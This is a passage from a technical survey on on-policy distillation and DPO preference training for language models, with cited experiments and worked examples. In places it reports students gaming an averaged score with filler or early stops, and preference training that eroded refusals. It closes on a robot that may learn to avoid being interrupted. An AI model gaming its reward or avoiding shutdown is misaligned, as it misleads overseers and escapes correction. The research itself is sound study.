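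The assumptions are substantial. One is that the same weights are used at every step. A language model meets this condition, and sharing weights is also the best answer to the fourth premise, because what the network learns at one prefix affects what it does at others. If each step has a separate policy, the quadratic penalty returns, and DAgger can remove it. The author should also be predictable. If the author varies, the error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the number of trajectories needed can again grow with $T^2$, although methods that consult the author during training have the same worst case.

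The most doubtful assumption for language models is that the learner can represent the author's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same architecture as the expert in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, and found that longer trajectories did not make imitation worse. But imitation did get worse with longer strings when a transformer had to close brackets in the right order. They attribute this to the task, which requires a more complex policy as the strings grow.

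A small model cannot fully reproduce a large teacher, so ordinary distillation violates this assumption. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) cites a proof by Rohatgi and colleagues that next-token prediction then does worse than the best available student by a factor that can grow in proportion to length. Foster and colleagues give an extreme two-step example in which the author's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the correct second action is easy to learn from any state. A learner with only recordings of the author has to master the first step, which takes a great many recordings. With DAgger, it can get the first step wrong and learn to recover at the second.

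The first premise also depends on the model doing well on the prefixes it trained on. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a task where it doesn't. The model reads a list of connections that form several separate paths from one starting point, and has to write out the path to a named end point. Only the first step is difficult. But with teacher forcing, the model sees the correct first step when it predicts the second, so it can look up the next point in the list. Once it learns to do this, predicting the later tokens doesn't help it learn to plan, and it chooses the first step at random. The model fails before it has written anything of its own, so drift cannot be the cause. The task becomes easy if the training text gives the path backwards.

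### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation is close to DAgger with a larger model in the author's place. The student writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, and the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \sum_t \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \big].$$

This is the KL divergence with the student first, often called the reverse KL. In practice, each token's reward is the bracket with its sign reversed, and in Thinking Machines' version that reward doesn't depend on later tokens. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A sampled "yes" scores $\ln(0.6/0.9) = -0.41$, and a sampled "no" scores $\ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39$. Training shifts probability from "yes" to "no" until the two models match. The teacher only has to process the finished text once, which takes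 much less compute than generating answers itself.

Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, on a stronger model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model scored 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. On-policy distillation then raised its score to 70% in about 150 steps. The table compares the compute this took with the estimated compute needed to reach 70% by training on more of the stronger model's answers. It also includes an earlier comparison by the Qwen team.

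| Run by | Further training | AIME 2024 | Cost of the further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Teacher-written answers, up to 2 million prompts | 60% to about 70% (extrapolated) | 4.9 × 10²¹ operations |
| Thinking Machines | On-policy distillation | 60% to 70% | 0.17 × 10²¹ operations |
| Qwen team | Reinforcement learning | 55.0% to 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| Qwen team | On-policy distillation | 55.0% to 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |

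The 30-fold saving in the first pair of rows counts the compute the teacher uses to write its answers. If someone has already published those answers, the saving is about ninefold. Both figures depend on the extrapolated score. The Qwen team also found gains outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, on-policy distillation raised the score from 55.6% to 63.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 61.3%.

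These savings may not come from the student writing its own text, because on-policy distillation also uses a different loss from fine-tuning on teacher-written answers. Thinking Machines measured the effect of denser feedback separately. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, then used that model to teach a copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. The learner wrote its own text in both cases, so the speedup came from the teacher scoring every token.

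One of Thinking Machines' examples also suggests a weakness. A small student model is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher model, which answers correctly when asked directly, gives low scores to the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning. But it does not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text.

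### When the teacher goes along with the mistake

Ross and colleagues' better bound holds only if the author can recover from the learner's mistakes. In 2026, several groups found that teacher models often can't recover from a student's mistakes, or that the teachers' scores don't indicate how the student could recover.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pass the Baton*, looked for places where the teacher's most likely next word signalled a change of direction, such as "Wait" or "But", while no such word was among the student's five most likely. In a test without any training, they let a 4-billion-parameter teacher take over briefly at these places while a 1.7-billion-parameter student solved 128 problems. When the teacher supplied only that one word, 0.35% of all the text, accuracy rose from 27.7% to 35.0%. Longer takeovers gave 42.0% accuracy at the earliest opportunities, but those of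 the same length gave only 34.0% and then 29.5% as they came later. The gap between the two models' probabilities also shrank as the text went on. Even when the teacher wrote more than a quarter of the text, accuracy reached only 43.6%, compared with 60.6% for the teacher alone.

Ma (2026), in *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, measured how often a student model and its teacher agree on the tokens in wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter student wrote 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, and the 32-billion-parameter teacher scored them. Ma counted a token as agreement if its divergence score was at most 0.15, meaning the student's probability was between about 0.6 and 1.8 times the teacher's. The second column below gives the same measurement for problems the teacher solved in all four of its own attempts.

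| Share of response tokens | All problems | Problems the teacher always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, models agree | 24.58% | 79.43% |
| Right answer, models differ | 1.61% | 4.66% |
| Wrong answer, models agree | 67.84% | 14.76% |
| Wrong answer, models differ | 5.96% | 1.16% |

The 67.84% is high partly because the student got only 36% of the answers right and its wrong answers were longer, so about 74% of all tokens belonged to wrong answers. Most tokens in any answer are also routine and easy for both models to predict, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of the tokens were mistakes. More importantly, agreement depended little on whether the answer was right. According to the table, the models agreed on 94% of the tokens in right answers and 92% of those in wrong ones. On the problems the teacher always solved, the figures were 94% and 93%. Even a teacher that can reliably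 solve a problem scores the tokens of a wrong answer much like those of a right one.

Leaving wrong answers out of training, or adding a term that favoured right answers over wrong ones, did not consistently reduce the agreement on failures. Ma points out that any rule based only on the local divergence and the final result cannot distinguish a sound early step from a hopeless late one when both values are the same. Finding the error requires more information, such as whether the teacher can still reach the right answer from a given prefix.

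Two other failures come from the way sampled-token scores work. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a student with a teacher that used a different special marker to end its answers. The teacher's scores lowered the probability of the student's marker, but the student almost never sampled the teacher's marker, so it had no chance to learn it. The student's answers became long and repetitive, while its probabilities stayed close to the teacher's. The teacher also repeated itself more often when it continued these repetitive openings. Aligning the two markers removed the collapse, so this case doesn't show that long answers always go wrong. As a broader remedy, Zhang and colleagues switch to the KL divergence with the teacher first where the student gives little probability to the teacher's most likely tokens. This raises the probability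 of those tokens even if the student never samples them. Average accuracy in mathematics rose by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a different fault in the arithmetic. Their objective averages the scores of an answer's tokens, so a student can raise a bad average by adding filler. If 100 tokens of wrong reasoning average −0.5, adding 400 filler tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.1. In one run the answers grew to the length limit, and in another the student learned to stop after a safe opening sentence, before the difficult tokens. The average score kept rising in both runs while accuracy fell.

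Wang and colleagues also tried four teachers on one 1.7-billion-parameter student, and the strongest teacher produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. To find out why, they subtracted the teacher's average score on the student's wrong answers from its average score on the right ones. For the strongest teacher, the difference was negative throughout, meaning it scored wrong answers higher on average than right ones. The best student came from a smaller teacher, for which the difference went from negative to positive during training.

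### Fresh samples or the student's own samples?

If the student's own text can make the teacher's feedback less reliable, constantly renewing that text may not help. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* They had the student write one answer to each prompt before training and used those answers throughout. They used the same loss as ordinary on-policy distillation and recomputed the student's probabilities at every step, so each token's score still changed as the student learned.

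The fixed answers did better in 14 of 17 teacher–student pairs, by up to 13.6 points, and training was up to 11.4 times faster. Fresh answers did better in the other three, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The similarity of the two models at the start best predicted the result. Zhao and colleagues measured it as the overlap between each model's 64 most likely next tokens. The large gains for fixed answers all came from pairs with an overlap of about 57% to 64%. Fresh answers had their largest lead in a pair with an overlap of 87%.

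Further runs suggest that the fresh text itself lowers accuracy when overlap is low. When Zhao and colleagues switched students from fixed answers to fresh ones, accuracy in the low-overlap pairs fell to the level of students that had used fresh answers all along. In the pair with 87% overlap, the same switch raised accuracy. Allowing longer answers in training hurt a low-overlap pair and helped a high-overlap one. This fits what Xu and colleagues saw. During on-policy distillation, a student's answers tend to grow longer than the initial student's, and a dissimilar teacher is least useful in the later parts of a long answer.

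Cutting answers short is only a partial solution. Xu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter student with several methods and averaged its scores over eight mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary on-policy distillation scored 41.2%, and limiting answers to 4,096 tokens raised this to 45.5%. Their own method, which lets the teacher write a few paragraphs at up to two early turning points and then trains on the mixed text, scored 47.0%. Letting the teacher step in four times instead of two lowered the score to 44.0%. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the first quarter of each fixed answer and added more answers to make up for the missing text, the student learned more slowly and ended up worse than with whole answers.

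In the cleanest available test of whether authorship matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's fixed answers with the teacher's and kept everything else the same, including the age of the text and the scoring rule. The student's answers gave better results in both teacher-student pairs they tried. However, the test covers only those two pairs, and its loss is a true reverse KL only for text that the student samples, which may have put the teacher's text at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues found similar evidence with a more common loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on teacher-written answers reached only 33.2% on their benchmarks, but their comparison changed the loss as well as the author.

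Liu and colleagues prove that a student can reach the best possible guarantee for the reverse KL from teacher-written text alone, provided that the teacher gives enough probability to anything the student might write. But their proof uses a specially designed algorithm, not the losses in common use. Teacher-written text can also be more informative than student-written text scored by the teacher, because it shows which tokens the teacher is likely to produce. Scoring only the student's tokens may not reveal these, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' end marker.

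Liu and colleagues also show that training on the learner's own text can go wrong, because that text may be a poor basis for judging an improved learner. Suppose a bad policy often visits a state that a good policy would handle badly but almost never reaches. The good policy then looks worse when judged on the bad policy's trajectories, so a learner that starts with the bad policy may never switch. Their correction gives less weight to prefixes that the policy being evaluated would rarely reach.

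On this evidence, who wrote the text matters more than how recently it was written, at least for distillation between dissimilar models. Once training starts, the initial student's answers are strictly off-policy, but they remain close to what the student would write. In Yu and colleagues' runs, the gap between the student before training and the same student 100 or 200 steps later was less than half of what distillation could tolerate. Old answers therefore keep most of the benefit of familiar prefixes, and they avoid the long, unhelpful answers that some students drift into. However, when the student was a base model without instruction training, its initial answers were too weak, and fresh ones did better.

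By contrast, old samples did harm in supervised training for shorter reasoning and in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, probably because the feedback in those runs stayed the same as the model changed. The old text was either the target itself or contained the mistakes that the model had to correct. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, each token's score compared the teacher with the current student, so a token stopped changing the weights once the two agreed about it.

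## Preference training on the model's own answers and on other answers

A preference pair records which of two answers is better but, unlike a teacher's token scores, doesn't set a target probability. A model can fit the pair by raising the probability of the better answer, lowering that of the worse one, or lowering both but the worse one further. Which of these happens depends partly on where the answers came from.

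### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Let $r(x,y)$ be a score for how good people find the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty holds the trained model near it. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, turned this objective into a loss on pairs. The derivation takes four steps, which Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) restate in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*:

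1. Find the best policy. The objective equals $-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $\pi$, where $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$ and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The maximum is therefore at $\pi = \pi^*$.
2. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$.
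3. Assume that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons. Both answers have the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels.
4. Put the model being trained in place of $\pi^*$, and take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-) \sim \mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

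The objective at the top averages over answers from the model being trained, while the DPO loss averages over whatever pairs the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains, with no importance weight. In principle it doesn't need one, because the chance that a person prefers one of two given answers doesn't depend on who wrote them. $\pi^*$ therefore minimizes the loss for any source of pairs. But if the pairs leave some answers out, many other policies minimize it too.

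### Answers missing from the pairs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show how badly this can go with an example of three possible answers, of which the starting model only ever writes two. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the rewards implied by the trained model are too low by 0.01 for both of those answers. Each then has $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of the probability it should have, and the missing 10% goes to the third answer. The difference between the two rewards is exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum. Yet the model now writes something that the starting model never would, and its KL divergence from the starting model is infinite. (A real language model gives every answer some probability, so the divergence would be large instead of infinite.)

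To rule this out, DPO needs what Song and colleagues call *global coverage*, which means that no policy the model could learn makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as it is under the source of the pairs. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implied rewards. Reinforcement learning needs only *local coverage*, which is the same condition for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model.

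Reinforcement learning needs less because it computes the KL penalty on answers the language model has just generated. Its reward model is trained on the same pairs and may be just as wrong about the third answer. But once the language model starts to write that answer, the answer appears in the samples, and the penalty lowers its probability again. This works as long as the reward model's scores have a limit, since an unlimited score could outweigh any penalty.

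In this proof the starting model itself writes the pairs, so the weakness comes from using a fixed set of answers, not from using another author's text. Pairs from several other models could cover more of the possible answers than two samples from the model being trained.

Song and colleagues tested their account by adding only the missing KL penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, applies the DPO loss to the usual fixed pairs and computes the penalty from unlabelled answers that the model writes during training. On a summarization task, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO, and its divergence from the starting model was 49 rather than 69. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. Both methods used the same labelled pairs,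 so HyPO's extra gain came from the penalty on the model's own text.

A developer can also have the model write new pairs during training. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), each update on a large enough batch then makes the model's answers cover the target policy better, so the next batch is more informative than the last.

### How the preferred answer can become rarer

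Suppose the preferred and the rejected answer both start with a log-probability of −100. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on this pair is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. After some training, the log-probability of the preferred answer is −110 and that of the rejected one is −140. The difference has grown from 0 to 30, the quantity inside $\sigma$ has grown from 0 to 3, and the loss has fallen to 0.05. But the model is now $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times less likely to produce the preferred answer. The loss would be the same if the preferred answer had risen to −70 and the rejected one had stayed at −100.

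Preference training can lower the probability of the preferred answer, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call *likelihood displacement*. It is common, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical problem for DPO and its variants. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the preferred answer loses must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

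Displacement can be what the developer wants. Song and colleagues describe a model that scores answers by features they share, so that it can generalize to answers outside the data. Suppose there are three answers of increasing detail, each with a probability of one third, and the training pairs compare only the first two and favour the more detailed one. If training lowers the first answer's score by one, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third by one, their probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred answer has lost probability to the third, which was in none of the pairs. This improves the model if people like the extra detail, but makes it worse if they find the third answer tedious.

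### Similar answers

Razin and colleagues looked for the simplest case in which displacement does harm. They gave models a statement to agree or disagree with in one word, and ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of words. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every case. The table gives averages over ten prompts, at the point in training where the fall was largest.

| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
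|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another spelling of "No"; several of "Yes" |

The probability went to harmless variants of the preferred word when the two words were opposites, but some of it went to words with the opposite meaning when the two were close in meaning.

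This happens because of how a model chooses words. It turns the text so far into a list of numbers $h$, its hidden state, and has another list $W_z$ for each token $z$. The token's score is the inner product of the two lists, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. To widen the gap between the scores of $y^+$ and $y^-$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so the score of every token $z$ changes in proportion to the inner product of $W_z$ with that difference.

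Suppose each list has two entries, one for how negative a word is and one for how common it is as a one-word reply. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 0) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Moving $h$ in that direction changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −4 and of "Yes" by +4. "No" gains on "Never", which is the aim of training on this pair, but "Yes" gains the most. The subtraction mostly cancels the negativity that "No" and "Never" share, and the remainder happens to point towards "Yes". Real training also changes the $W$ lists, which directly raises the score of "No" somewhat, but Razin and colleagues prove that similarity between the two words still pushes it down.

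For longer answers, they derive a similarity score from the hidden states. If $h^+$ is the sum of the hidden states along the preferred answer and $h^-$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$\langle h^+, h^- \rangle - \|h^+\|^2.$$

They sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained three models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The probability of the preferred answers fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits between the two answers did not predict the drop. So the preferred answer will not necessarily become less likely just because it is a person's light edit of the model's draft.

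A model's own answers to one prompt are often alike, and Razin and colleagues found the most serious damage when training on such answers. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, marked refusals as better than compliance, and used a small comparison model, PairRM, to break ties. Both models already refused most requests, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but after DPO, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%.

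Human-labeled pairs from various other models caused no such fall. Refusals also rose when Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of each model's own pairs whose answers were least similar (adjusted for length), so text from other models was not necessary to prevent the fall. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented it, though refusals rose less. The harm came from pairing answers that were too similar, which on-policy sampling makes more likely when a model already behaves consistently.

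### Rejected answers the model would never write

Supplied pairs carry a different risk, which Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the *squeezing effect* in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. It arises when training lowers the probability of an answer that was already improbable. Lowering the log-probability of one token lowers its score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its own current probability. The table applies one such update, with a step size of 2, to a choice between four tokens.

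| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.749 | 0.287 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.206 | 0.583 |
| C | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.001 |

Pushing down D frees only a thousandth of the probability, but it still raises A the most, and A's probability grows at the expense of B and C. Pushing down A, which the model often writes, frees much more probability, which goes to the other tokens.

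DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. Where both answers have the same prefix, the two pushes cancel for every token except the preferred and the rejected one, so nothing is squeezed. Once the answers diverge, their prefixes differ, and training pushes down the rejected tokens at prefixes where it pushes nothing up. Since all prefixes share the same weights, the squeeze can spread to other answers, including the preferred one. Ren and Sutherland found that after a long enough run of DPO on supplied pairs, even the preferred answers become less likely, and probability concentrates on whatever answer the model was already most confident in.

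A model usually assigns fairly high probability to a rejected answer that it wrote itself, so this theory predicts less squeezing with on-policy pairs. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), offers this as an explanation for the advantage of on-policy DPO and tests a remedy based on it. Before DPO, the model trains on both the preferred and rejected answers with the ordinary supervised loss. This makes the rejected answers probable enough for DPO to lower their probability safely. Other answers then lost probability more slowly during DPO.

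Supplied pairs vary a lot in how badly they fit a model. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which trains models that read images, measured the fit with a score that is strongly negative for pairs far from what the base model would write. A standard set of supplied pairs averaged −58.5, and 68% of them scored below zero. Two sets of the model's own pairs averaged 12.4 and 45.6, though 44% of the pairs in the set with the higher average scored below zero. The score predicts how hard the pairs will be to learn from but does not measure any difference in the trained model.

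A simpler idea is to weaken the downward push on rejected answers. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adjusts the push using the model's current probabilities for each pair, so that a rejected answer the model has already suppressed stops dominating the update. Removing the push altogether could be a mistake. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), the push had no clear effect on the model's final behaviour on data like the training set, but late in training it did shape behaviour on other data. This may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

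### Experiments that change who wrote the pairs

Early comparisons favoured the model's own answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, compared supervised, contrastive and reinforcement learning methods on small constructed problems and on full-size language models. They recommend training on the model's own answers, even mediocre ones, with a loss that lowers the probability of the worse ones. They argue that both practices make a model concentrate its probability on a few good answers instead of spreading it over everything in the data. In the same year, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why online methods outperform offline ones. According to Song and colleagues, Tang's group concluded that a high-quality policy requires on-policy sampling.

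Part of that lead comes from how recently the model wrote the answers. Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of DPO, all trained on the model's own answers. One used a fixed set from the starting model, one generated new answers continually, and one, which they call semi-online, generated new answers at intervals. On both mathematics and open-ended instructions, the two versions with new answers performed about equally well and clearly beat the fixed set.

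In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) varied which model wrote the answers used for preference training. They worked with EuroLLM-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages, and 20,000 prompts in English and six other languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a separate reward model scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average became the rejected one. They then repeated the procedure with answers from another model, aya-3B, and trained EuroLLM-9B on those.

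EuroLLM-9B gained up to 3.6 points on a set of multilingual benchmarks when trained on its own pairs, and at most 1.7 when trained on aya-3B's pairs. This difference is not decisive, because the 3.6 comes from a single setting, in which the model was trained only on Italian and evaluated on three Italian tests. The Italian scores were erratic throughout. In another experiment, changing only the language of the prompts moved the Italian result from −1.3 to +7.3. The table shows the changes when the model was trained on all seven languages together.

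| Test language | Own pairs | aya-3B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |

Pairs of the model's own answers did better in five of the seven languages, by 0.6 or 0.7 points. Across all seven, the average gain was 0.4 points with the model's own pairs and 0.2 with pairs from aya-3B.

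The swap changed more than who wrote the answers, so it can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that authorship, rather than data quality, explains the difference. aya-3B is a third of the size of EuroLLM-9B, and its answers earned lower rewards. It also sampled at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7. A lower temperature makes the choice of tokens less random, so aya-3B's 64 answers to a prompt were probably more alike, with less contrast between the best and a poor one. When aya-3B trained on its own pairs, its largest gain was only 0.6 points, so the pairs may have been weak training data for any model.

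Zhang and colleagues also tried regenerating EuroLLM-9B's answers during training, with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64. Training on the fixed answers raised scores on Danish tests by about 0.6 points, while training on the regenerated answers left them within 0.2 points of the starting model's. This is the opposite of what Lanchantin and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to exploit the reward model's biases, but they call the result suggestive because it covers only one language and one online method.

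### When supplied pairs work better

Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that pairs of a model's own answers are not always the right choice. They trained five models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using either the dataset's answers, which came from various models, or two answers from the model being trained. PairRM labelled both kinds of pair. Each model then wrote new answers and had a second round of training on either kind of pair.

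The table shows the change, in percentage points, in each model's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2.0. The second column gives the share of direct comparisons in which PairRM preferred the model's own answers to those in the dataset.

| Starting point | Own answers preferred | Dataset pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| … after dataset pairs | 66% | +0.1 | +12.8 |
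| … after own pairs | 69% | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| … after dataset pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| … after own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| … after dataset pairs | 47% | +2.0 | +0.4 |
| … after own pairs | 38% | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| … after dataset pairs | 25% | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| … after own pairs | 23% | +1.5 | +1.3 |
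| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| … after dataset pairs | 26% | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| … after own pairs | 24% | +1.8 | +1.2 |

Training Llama on preference pairs of its own answers improved it three times as much as training it on pairs from a dataset, but for Zephyr the improvement was less than half as large. Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own pairs, unless it had already trained on some.

Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, a model hasn't yet learned what people like, rarely writes a good answer, and learns most from diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has roughly learned what people like and needs high-quality answers to improve further.

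The test for which stage a model is in uses PairRM to compare the model's two answers with the dataset's two on each of 2,000 prompts. If PairRM ranks the dataset's answers higher more often, the model is in the injection stage and should train on the dataset. Otherwise, it should train on its own answers. (One caption in the paper defines the score the other way round, but only this reading fits the procedure and the results.) The test takes about 3% of the compute needed for one pass through the training data.

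The rule picks the better kind of pair in 14 of the 15 rows, but so does the simpler rule of using own pairs for Llama and dataset pairs for every other model. The estimate adds something only where the best choice changes for the same model, which happens only with Zephyr. After a round on dataset pairs, the rule correctly picked Zephyr's own pairs. After a round on its own pairs, the rule picked them again, but dataset pairs turned out 3 points better.

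Sun and colleagues attribute this failed prediction to the quality of Zephyr's answers. Zephyr's answers won only 46% of comparisons with the dataset's when GPT-4 was the judge, but 58% when PairRM was, so the stage a model appears to be in can depend on the judge. The rule also failed once with another preference loss, SLiC-HF. After Llama had trained on dataset pairs, Llama's own answers won 66% of the comparisons judged by PairRM, but training on them lowered its score from 28.9% to 12.7%.

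An experiment that separates authorship from the other properties of the pairs gives the two-stage theory better support. Sun and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write pairs for Zephyr. Like the dataset pairs, these were not written by Zephyr itself. But GPT-4 preferred Llama's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 59% of the time, and the two answers in each Llama pair were closer together than those in the dataset pairs.

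| Pairs used to train Zephyr | Gain from the start | Gain after a round on dataset pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Written by Llama | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr's own | +5.6 | +12.5 |

From the start, Llama's pairs and Zephyr's own worked equally well, and the dataset's worked far better than either. The dataset's pairs stood out for their diversity. Authorship can't explain their advantage, and neither can quality, since Llama's answers were better than the dataset's. Sun and colleagues measure diversity as the gap between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the two answers in a pair, so it reflects contrast within pairs rather than variety across them. Razin and colleagues' similarity score is a different measure, but both results suggest that pairs of similar answers make poor training data.

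In the second round, the version of Zephyr trained on its own pairs scored 4 points higher, after adjusting for length, than the version trained on Llama's. This is the closest the experiment comes to showing an advantage for the model's own writing. But without the adjustment, both versions scored about 37%. Sun and colleagues also did not compare the quality of Llama's answers with that of Zephyr's new ones.

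Training a strong model on pairs of its own answers may work well mainly because those answers are good. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) find in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the preferred answers matters most to the result. They also show in theory that online DPO amounts to supervised training on the preferred answers, as Zhang and colleagues note. On that view, a weak model gains little from its own pairs because even the better of two poor answers is a poor target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *InCo-DPO*: the model's ability limits the quality of its own answers, while better answers from elsewhere shift the distribution.

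Which answers work better for preference training also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) found that pairs of the model's own answers worked better for mathematics and programming, where answers are plainly right or wrong, while pairs of answers from other sources worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations. Simply mixing the two kinds improved overall results by about 6% over using either alone, and by about 3% over more complicated ways of combining them.

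## When a person edits or overrides the model's output

When a person edits a model's draft, the rewarded text is partly the model's and partly the editor's. The trainer has to decide whose choices the reward should reinforce. Reinforcement learning researchers first studied this problem with robots that a human operator can stop.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes inside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, the operator shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore yields an average reward of 0.5, and the robot may learn to stay inside, although the operator still considers the outdoor work more important. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training have no lasting effect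 on what it learns, so that it ends up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again.

### The chosen action and the executed action

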